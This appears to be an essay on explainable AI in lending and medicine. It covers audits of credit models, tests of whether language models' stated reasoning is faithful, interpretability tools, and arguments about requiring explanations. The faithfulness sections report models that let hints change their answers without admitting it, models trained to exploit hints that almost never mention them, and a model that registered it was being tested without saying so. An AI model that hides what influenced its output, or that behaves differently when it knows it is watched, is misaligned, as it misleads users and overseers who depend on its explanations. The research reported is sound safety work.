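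Checking a lender's explanations is of limited help to an examiner. With only the explanation and the decision, an examiner can at best check that the two are consistent. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model hardly needs the explanation, because the examiner can test the model's decisions directly. They are right when the aim is to prove that a lender broke the law, but an explanation can still suggest what to test, as the rule about asthma did in the pneumonia project.

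### Testing decisions directly

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 420 of 1,000 from another. It sends the 980 people it refuses accurate notices, most of which cite high debt. No applicant could discover the gap from their own notice, and an examiner who read all 980 would still not know how many people the lender had approved. Counting the approvals in each group would reveal the gap. ProPublica found the disparity in COMPAS scores in a similar way, without having the formula.

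The count does not show whether the gap is unlawful, since debts may differ between the groups. An examiner with access to the model can learn more by running all 2,000 applications again with one input changed. If every applicant is given the same district, and approvals in the second group rise from 420 to 540 while the first group stays at 600, then the use of district accounts for 120 of the 180 approvals by which the groups differed. Someone still has to choose which district to enter, but the examiner now makes that choice instead of the lender. The law then determines whether a lender may use district at all.

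Direct tests find only what the examiner thinks to look for, and they require data on group membership, which lenders often lack. American lenders generally may not ask about race for loans other than mortgages. In the EU, the July 2026 amendment makes such data easier to use. Its new Article 4a lets organisations that supply or use AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not be good enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require organisations that use AI systems to do this work.

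Authorities also need access to the model. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already demand any information they need for their work. The amendment gives similar powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI, over the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of very large online platforms. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, can copy records during an inspection, and can fine a company for misleading answers. Combining access with explanations is sensible because inspectors can use the company's explanation to decide where to look and their own access to check whether it is true. Financial supervisors still oversee many of the AI systems that banks provide, and they would need comparable access.

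None of this evidence shows whether examiners catch more violations with explanations than without them. Bordt and colleagues offer an argument with demonstrations, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe rules and their shortcomings, and the FinRegLab study tested tools, not the people who enforce the law. An experiment like the trials with clinicians could test this. Researchers would ask examiners to review a set of lending models, some with a planted unlawful rule, and randomly assign each examiner to receive approval data alone, approval data with explanations, or approval data with the ability to run the model. They would then count the violations each group found and the lawful models it wrongly flagged.

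## Can language models explain their own outputs?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike a credit formula, it can reply in clear English when someone asks for its reasons. A bank that used one to assess loan applications could ask it for a decision and a reason together. The reason would probably be concise and intelligible, as the Court of Justice requires of explanations under the GDPR. But the Court also requires companies to explain what they actually applied to the person's data, and fluent writing is not evidence that the model's stated reason does this.

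### Why scores for input words say little

Developers can compute feature attributions for a language model by treating each input token as a feature. The results are manageable when the output is a single label, but in a long answer every output token has its own set of scores. If a model reads a 300-token loan file and writes a 400-token letter, there are 120,000 scores, plus 79,800 for the effect of earlier tokens in the letter on later ones.

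Adding up the scores gives one number per input word, but that number doesn't distinguish words that affected the decision from words that affected only the phrasing. The applicant's name would score highly because the letter repeats it. Even an accurate score doesn't show how the model used a word. If "nurse" scores highly in a refusal, the cause could be a typical nurse's salary, the security of the job or the sex of most nurses, and a court would treat these very differently.

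### Why a stated reason need not be the real one

A language model writes its explanation in the same way as the rest of its output, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. No separate part of the program looks up how it reached the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some components estimated the sum while others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which is a valid method but not how it had computed the sum.

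*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explaining why an answer is correct from explaining how the model arrived at it. Language models usually offer the first kind of explanation, and users often mistake it for the second. The researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated its responses as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers, while three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

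Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses the text as input while producing the answer, so it can affect the result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites research in which models kept writing reasoning long after their answer was fixed.

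### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test of stated reasoning in 2023. They added misleading clues to questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that the clues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. A typical version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
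3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 40 of those cases, the model scores 40%. Some of those changes could be accidental, since a model guessing among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.

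In a 2025 study, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether two models trained to reason at length would acknowledge hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When models were rewarded in training for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including more explicit hints, changes to the model since the earlier test, and a different way of counting acknowledgement.

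The results depend heavily on the method of counting. Young judged every case in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
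|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The problem is clearest with the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not classify it as relying on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint and then argue for the hinted answer on other grounds. A model's faithfulness therefore should not be reduced to a single percentage.

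Users may see even less than these figures suggest. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the final answers. A bank that sent applicants only the final answer would leave out the reasoning, which is more informative.

A bank's model would also get much of its information from files, where nobody labels it as a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,000 prompts that revealed a user's preference, such as for liberal or conservative politics. Some prompts stated the preference directly, and others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. This information came either in the user's message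 or through a software tool.

All 15 models were less likely to state that they were tailoring an answer when they had to infer the preference, and when it came through a tool rather than a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close that gap. A bank or clinic would want to know what influenced the output in these conditions, where the stated reasoning was least informative.

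### Can explanations predict what a model will do?

The hint test looks for one omission at a time, so it may miss what is useful in the rest of an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. If a model diagnoses heart disease and its explanation stresses the patient's age, the observer should do better at guessing its answer for a younger patient. They measured

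(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 78%, they remove 8 of the 30 percentage points of error and score 27%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects including health, income and bank marketing, and found scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped the observer more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about that model.

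This is the best evidence for such explanations, but it has two limits. The observers were other language models, so people might benefit less. And between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A refused applicant who received an explanation like this would have no way to tell that it was misleading.

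### Effects on people who decide

A loan officer could still benefit from an unfaithful explanation if it contained good arguments about the case. But experiments with explanations written by language models have so far had much the same results as experiments with feature attributions.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, divided 320 people into eight groups of 40. Four groups judged whether a person's income was above a threshold, and four judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions by the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

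Explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Surprisingly, only the neutral explanations clearly had this effect when compared with predictions alone, and the extremely persuasive ones had less effect. People learned the correct answer after every case, which is the kind of feedback that Berger and colleagues hoped would make explanations useful. It did not do so here, although 20 cases may be too few to learn from.

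A study of used-car prices found a small benefit from explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people, in four groups of 60, whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Some groups saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Explanations raised the share of right decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% for people who saw one verdict and from 63.1% to 66.9% for people who saw all three.

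Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance, but their measure is the share of correct decisions. With explanations, people followed correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice slightly less often, 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. If the advice had been correct only half the time, the same rates would have raised the share of correct decisions by about 1.2 points. Anyone who always followed the advice would have been correct 75% of the time, well above the average of every group.

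Kim and colleagues compared explanations against links to sources. In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

| What Theta provided | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
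| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, probably because people could check them, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. The sources were real and relevant links, which language models don't always supply. By the study's figures, sources alone are best if the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation are best if it is right more often.

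Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with an inconsistent explanation, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in particular questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to worry about more fluent models, because their explanations would contain fewer contradictions for readers to catch.

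A bank might also use a language model to explain a different model's predictions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, had GPT-4 write a comment on how each feature might have contributed to a random forest's prediction. GPT-4 had no access to the forest's calculation, so its comments were guesses. The comments did not significantly improve the decisions of the 134 people who predicted incomes or the 150 who predicted reoffending.

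Li and colleagues then built a program that chose which comments to show, and this did improve decisions. The program combined the forest's prediction with an estimate of what a person would decide alone, which generally gave a more accurate answer than either. It then picked comments likely to steer people towards that answer. Choosing comments this way amounts to targeted persuasion, and it would be more honest for a bank to show its staff the combined answer.

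### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study a model's internal parts rather than what it writes. The basic unit is the neuron, which computes one number from the numbers it receives and passes the result on. Tracing resembles feature attribution, but it scores neurons or groups of neurons instead of input words. Researchers can then switch off the highest-scoring ones to see whether the output changes.

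A trace is useful only if people can tell what its parts represent. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons were the wrong unit because many respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate a model's activity into features that are easier to interpret. By 2026 some doubted that this step was necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons gave descriptions as compact as the autoencoders' features, and introduced a tracing method that uses neurons directly.

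Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, supports part of this. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

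A model can still be too large to understand even if each of its neurons is readable, as Lipton argued of weighted sums with thousands of features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

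Tools that read a model's internal activity have already helped specialists. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated this activity into sentences and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but did not say so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Such tools may become more necessary, because Lindsey reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted its main effort from fully understanding models to more immediate safety work, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

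Explaining an ordinary output is a different task, and the tools have done badly at it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent a conversation and asked whether an edit to the user's prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to three tools for reading internal activity, including the one that writes sentences, did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools' output usually described both the edited concept and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other. The agent could not switch neurons off or change the input, so the result is not evidence against methods that do.

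Karvonen and colleagues found the causes of a model's outputs by editing prompts and running the model again. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the original names had caused the error. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, cost one or two dollars.

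A bank could test a disputed loan decision by running the application thirty times as it stands and thirty times with the debt removed, then telling the applicant how often each version was approved. This test doesn't require access to the model's neurons, which companies that sell access to language models rarely give. Even with that access, no tool yet turns a trace of neurons into a statement that an applicant could use or a court could check. A clinic could test a diagnosis in the same way by removing one symptom. But a doctor deciding whether the diagnosis is right needs evidence about the disease, and a link to a reliable source would help more than either the model's account of its reasoning or a list of its neurons.

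## What are the arguments for and against explaining every deployed model?

It is practical for a bank to run one disputed loan application through its model sixty times. Routine explanation is a bigger commitment, because the bank would explain every model it deploys before anyone complained. Much of the debate about whether this is worthwhile comes from medicine, where a wrong prediction or a misleading explanation can harm a patient.

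### Faults that nobody has noticed

One argument treats explanation as a kind of insurance:

1. Any model may have a serious fault that accuracy tests miss, and nobody knows in advance which models do.
2. Explaining a model costs little compared with the harm such a fault can do.
3. Organisations should therefore explain every model.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, come close to this view. They point out that a model can discriminate against some groups of patients, become unreliable when the incoming data change, or rely on accidental patterns. Because clinical trials are slow and expensive, they suggest that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial.

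The 2025 version of *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* makes more cautious claims for explainable AI than the 2022 version. The 2022 version asserted, without citing evidence, that explanations already led developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing. The 2025 version says only that developers may discard models this way. It also calls explainable AI "a useful tool" against loss of control, where the earlier version called it "our main tool".

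The argument leaves out how often an explanation would reveal the fault. Suppose one model in twenty has a fault that every other test has missed and that would cost £600,000. If explanations reveal a third of such faults, explaining a model is worth up to £10,000. If they reveal one in a hundred, it is worth £300. The studies of heatmaps and shortcuts give no reliable figure for how often working developers would find such faults. An organisation could spend the same money on more direct tests. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports examining each model before release, not explaining every output.

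### Reasons for the people affected

A second argument does not depend on finding faults:

1. People are entitled to plan their lives around the rules that others apply to them, and to challenge mistakes.
2. They can do neither without knowing the reasons for a decision.
3. Whoever makes an important decision about a person therefore owes them its reasons, even if a procedure without reasons would be right just as often.

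*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) brings together several versions of this argument. Vredenburgh bases it on a right to informed self-advocacy and Vaassen on personal autonomy. Lazar argues that organisations gain power over people by using AI, and that in a democracy they must show that this power is legitimate.

The philosopher Scott Robbins replies that the duty to explain applies to the decision, not to the tools behind it. A lender might therefore owe an applicant reasons for its decision but not an explanation of its model. Others propose that organisations publish a system's goals, error rates and biases, and how well its complaints procedure works. Buijsman, who designed one such scheme, accepts that it helps people object to a system as a whole but not to a mistake in their own case.

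Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that justification should replace explanation. They distinguish the reasons that led a decision-maker to a decision from the reasons that make the decision right. In their view, methods such as LIME and SHAP are presented as giving the first kind but give at most the second. If a model allocates donated organs, for example, the most important question is whether the pattern of allocation is morally defensible, and explaining how the model ranked one patient would not answer it.

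One of their examples weakens their argument. They imagine a fully transparent organ-allocation program that is fair except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a program does not always lead people to trust it. But people need to see the rule to know to distrust the program. A patient whom the program had marked down would also learn nothing from a general defence of the allocation.

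The argument that people are owed reasons for decisions about them is strong for loans, jobs and medical care, but it doesn't apply to every model. An electricity company that predicts which cables will fail owes nobody an explanation on these grounds.

### Learning from mistakes

Buijsman also argues that organisations need explanations to improve:

1. Every decision process makes mistakes, and its results over the years depend on how well the organisation corrects them.
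2. To make a targeted correction, the organisation must know why a mistake happened.
3. An opaque model hides the cause.
4. Organisations therefore have a reason to want explanations, even if they care only about results.

Developers can sometimes work out why a model makes mistakes from the mistakes alone. For example, Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. The moon's shape and colour make the cause fairly obvious. Buijsman answers that many mistakes are subtler, but admits that the hope of targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can do little to a network except retrain it on different data.

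Henin and Le Métayer propose another way to contest a model: a refused applicant suggests a different rule, and the organisation tests it against its own. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly what rule an opaque model follows, so it would be hard to say why the alternative was better. A lender could still run both on past applications and count the decisions that changed. That would show which rule led to fewer bad loans among the applicants the lender had approved, but not what the model had got wrong.

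### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against a general requirement in 2019:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, once trials have shown that they work.
2. Theories that seem to explain why a treatment works are often wrong.
3. A less accurate model harms patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
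4. Where knowledge of causes is poor, hospitals should therefore prefer the more accurate model, provided it has passed proper tests, whether or not anyone can explain it.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium affects mood. Surgeons, by contrast, long explained radical mastectomy by the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

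London also discusses the pneumonia project, and blames the use of data that were inadequate for the question, not the model's opacity. A trial of the actual decision would have revealed the problem, but only after some asthmatic patients had been sent home, whereas the readable rule revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided. They point out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody must control. They add that medicine should try to fill the gaps in its knowledge of how treatments work, rather than use them as a standard for AI. AI does differ from drugs in an important way, since a pill is the same in every hospital while a model receives different data in each. But repeated testing addresses this more directly than explanation does, and London also asks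 for such testing.

Buijsman accepts London's focus on results but points out that a model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the final decision. In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. In another, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

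A third example is less convincing. Buijsman reports that people who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with an AI that was 86% accurate. He attributes this to people keeping their own answer in 72% of disagreements. That doesn't explain the drop, because if people had switched in the other 28% regardless of who was right, their accuracy would have risen to about 64%. Either they switched much more readily when the AI was wrong, or the AI was less accurate on the reviews they saw.

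These experiments show that good advice can be wasted, but they don't show that explanations would prevent this. Buijsman accepts that feature scores and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's decisions. But in the studies that found this, people did not understand the model any better either, so Buijsman argues that they are weak evidence of what real understanding would achieve. This is a good reason for more research, but organisations have to choose from the methods that exist now.

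Buijsman cites more encouraging evidence from an experiment in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after it became less accurate.

Buijsman and London disagree less in practice than they seem to. Buijsman concedes that if people make better decisions with an opaque model, there is no objection to it based on results. London wants trials that measure what happens to patients, and these trials would also reveal doctors who had stopped paying attention.

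### Pursuing the real goals directly

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether opacity is the right problem to solve:

1. People want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination.
2. They can pursue those goals in other ways.
3. Treating interpretability as the goal therefore rules out good solutions too early.

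According to Buijsman, Krishnan thinks a good track record can justify relying on a model, and comparing outcomes between groups can reveal discrimination. Krishnan also suggests that knowing which features a model considered is enough for people to combine its advice with their own judgement. Buijsman points out that this last suggestion is the weakest, because experiments have given people that kind of information with little benefit.

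Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability* quotes the comparison with someone who answers a question by describing how their neurons are firing. The description might be true, but it would give no reason to accept the answer.

The main difficulty is that an organisation can pursue a goal directly only if it has thought of it, and in the pneumonia project the question about asthma came up only because a rule was readable. Krishnan's conclusion is modest enough to allow for this. Pedeferri quotes the paper as saying that it "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

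### False reassurance about one patient

The objection in Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, is aimed at explanations for individual decisions:

1. A clinician has to decide about one patient, so an explanation must be right about that patient.
2. Clinicians often cannot tell whether it is, and fall back on intuition.
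3. An explanation that looks sensible can therefore reassure them without good reason.
4. Hospitals should not expect present methods to make decisions about individual patients safer.

Ghassemi and colleagues accept that the same methods can help people study a model's general behaviour. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and co-authors made a similar complaint about "ersatz understanding", their term for the false impression of knowing how a model works.

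Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mainly affects images. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, a doctor can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. But an entry in a patient's record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning. If the explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless but the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a reason to disregard the prediction.

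This distinction is fair but answers only part of the objection. A doctor who learns that glucose mattered still doesn't know whether the model used it correctly. Doctors are also most likely to notice mistakes that conflict with their beliefs, and will see those that agree with them as confirmation.

Other philosophers defend approximate explanations in general. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that it is broadly right to put intelligibility ahead of completeness. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can improve users' working understanding of a model, make clinicians more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Experiments give little support to the claim about accuracy, because the average gain is small. Helping clinicians justify their decisions is not always a benefit, because they can use an unfaithful explanation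 to defend a wrong decision.

### What routine explanation costs

The main burden is usually staff time. Reading the explanations for a million credit decisions at 15 seconds each would take more than 4,000 hours.

Explanations can also disclose private data. Cinà and colleagues and Hall and colleagues both warn that explanations can help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital had trained the model only on patients with HIV, knowing that someone's record was used would reveal their diagnosis.

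Competitors can use explanations to copy a model. If the invented lender sent its refused applicant the SHAP interaction values of 10, 10, 5 and 20, along with the starting risk of 10, a rival could read off the whole formula. Hall and colleagues point out that outsiders can also use explanation methods to expose a harmful model that its owner keeps secret, so the public sometimes benefits when a company can't keep its model secret.

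A less obvious drawback is that explanations can shift responsibility to the user. If a loan officer follows a model's bad advice, the bank can say that the explanation was on the screen. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman argues that users should not be expected to judge whether a model's process is good enough, or to force changes when it isn't. Newman gives the example of pupils in England whose exam grades came from a simple algorithm that gave weight to their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The pupils learned how it worked and were outraged, but understanding it did not give them fairer grades, and they had to protest.

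### Matching explanation to the stakes

A common compromise is to require more explanation where mistakes do more harm. Hamilton Mann, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, contrasts medical diagnosis with film recommendations, where users mostly care whether the system works. Cinà and colleagues make the distinction within medicine. A program that reconstructs scans faster might need no explanation, whereas one that predicts complications might need it so that doctors can assess the reasons. They suggest that guidelines leave the choice of method to developers but require them to defend it.

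This would save a lot of pointless work. But an explanation won't necessarily prevent a mistake just because the stakes are high. Heatmaps did not change the emergency physicians' diagnoses, for example. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* offers a more precise test, under which opacity in a medical model is a problem if it might stop the model from working on new patients or impair the decisions clinicians make with it. An organisation that applied this test would have to identify the danger before choosing an explanation to reduce it.

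### Keeping the model out of the final decision

Buijsman's own compromise is to use opaque models for other jobs. One program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it without mentioning the program. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. The other radiologist worked independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. This saved work and found more cancers.

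A health insurer uses a third arrangement, in which a model approves the claims it scores highly and employees decide the rest without seeing any advice from the model. Anyone whose claim is refused can therefore get reasons from the employee who refused it.

This design avoids many of the problems with explaining a model, but it can hide unfairness. Suppose employees refuse one in five of the claims they see. If the model sends them 10% of one group's claims and 30% of another's, the insurer will refuse 2% of claims from the first group and 6% from the second. Even if every employee gives honest and accurate reasons, those reasons won't reveal the gap.

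### Explanations as statistics

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) suggest treating an explanation as a summary statistic. An average reduces a large set of data to one number, and an explanation similarly reduces a complicated function to a few numbers. Either is useful only if people know what question it answers.

Counterfactual explanations pass this test because they answer the question "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" Bordt and colleagues think most feature attributions fail. The methods are all meant to show which features are important, yet they give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

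SHAP values are precisely defined once somebody has fixed the baseline, but few loan officers or applicants would ever ask for an average over every possible order of the features.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations should not replace statistics that already answer the question, such as fairness measures. An auditor might use explanations afterwards to investigate why a model is unfair.

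The second argument against explaining every model is that most explanations are tools for experts. Even scientists often misread the p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Many think it is the chance that there is no effect. SHAP values are at least as complicated, so a bank that shows them to every loan officer should expect similar mistakes. Counterfactuals are an exception because people can read them without training.

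### Guidelines for practitioners

Besides their advice to use explanations for understanding a model and tests for deciding whether to trust it, Hall and colleagues offer three guidelines:

- Learn how people abuse explanations, for example to make a discriminatory model look fair.
- Do not rely only on a simplified copy of a model. Check it against methods that examine the model itself.
- Use highly readable models for decisions that can change or endanger lives.

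Hall and colleagues support their advice about trust by noting that banks trusted neural networks to detect fraud for years because they performed well, although nobody could explain them by today's standards. They also found a possible fairness problem in their own credit model by counting outcomes. The model gave women a favourable result 89% as often as men, and American regulators treat a figure below 80% as a warning sign. But among the customers it predicted would repay, women defaulted only 79% as often as men, so the model may have been giving men credit that they could not repay, at women's expense. Hall and colleagues advise against using explanations as the main check for fairness.

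Hall and colleagues also recommend explaining readable models. In one example, they computed Shapley values for a small decision tree that predicted credit-card default. The values attributed part of a customer's prediction to features that the tree had not used for that customer. Hall and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it could make refusal notices more consistent between similar models. A refused customer could reasonably object that the notice gave a reason the lender's model had not used.
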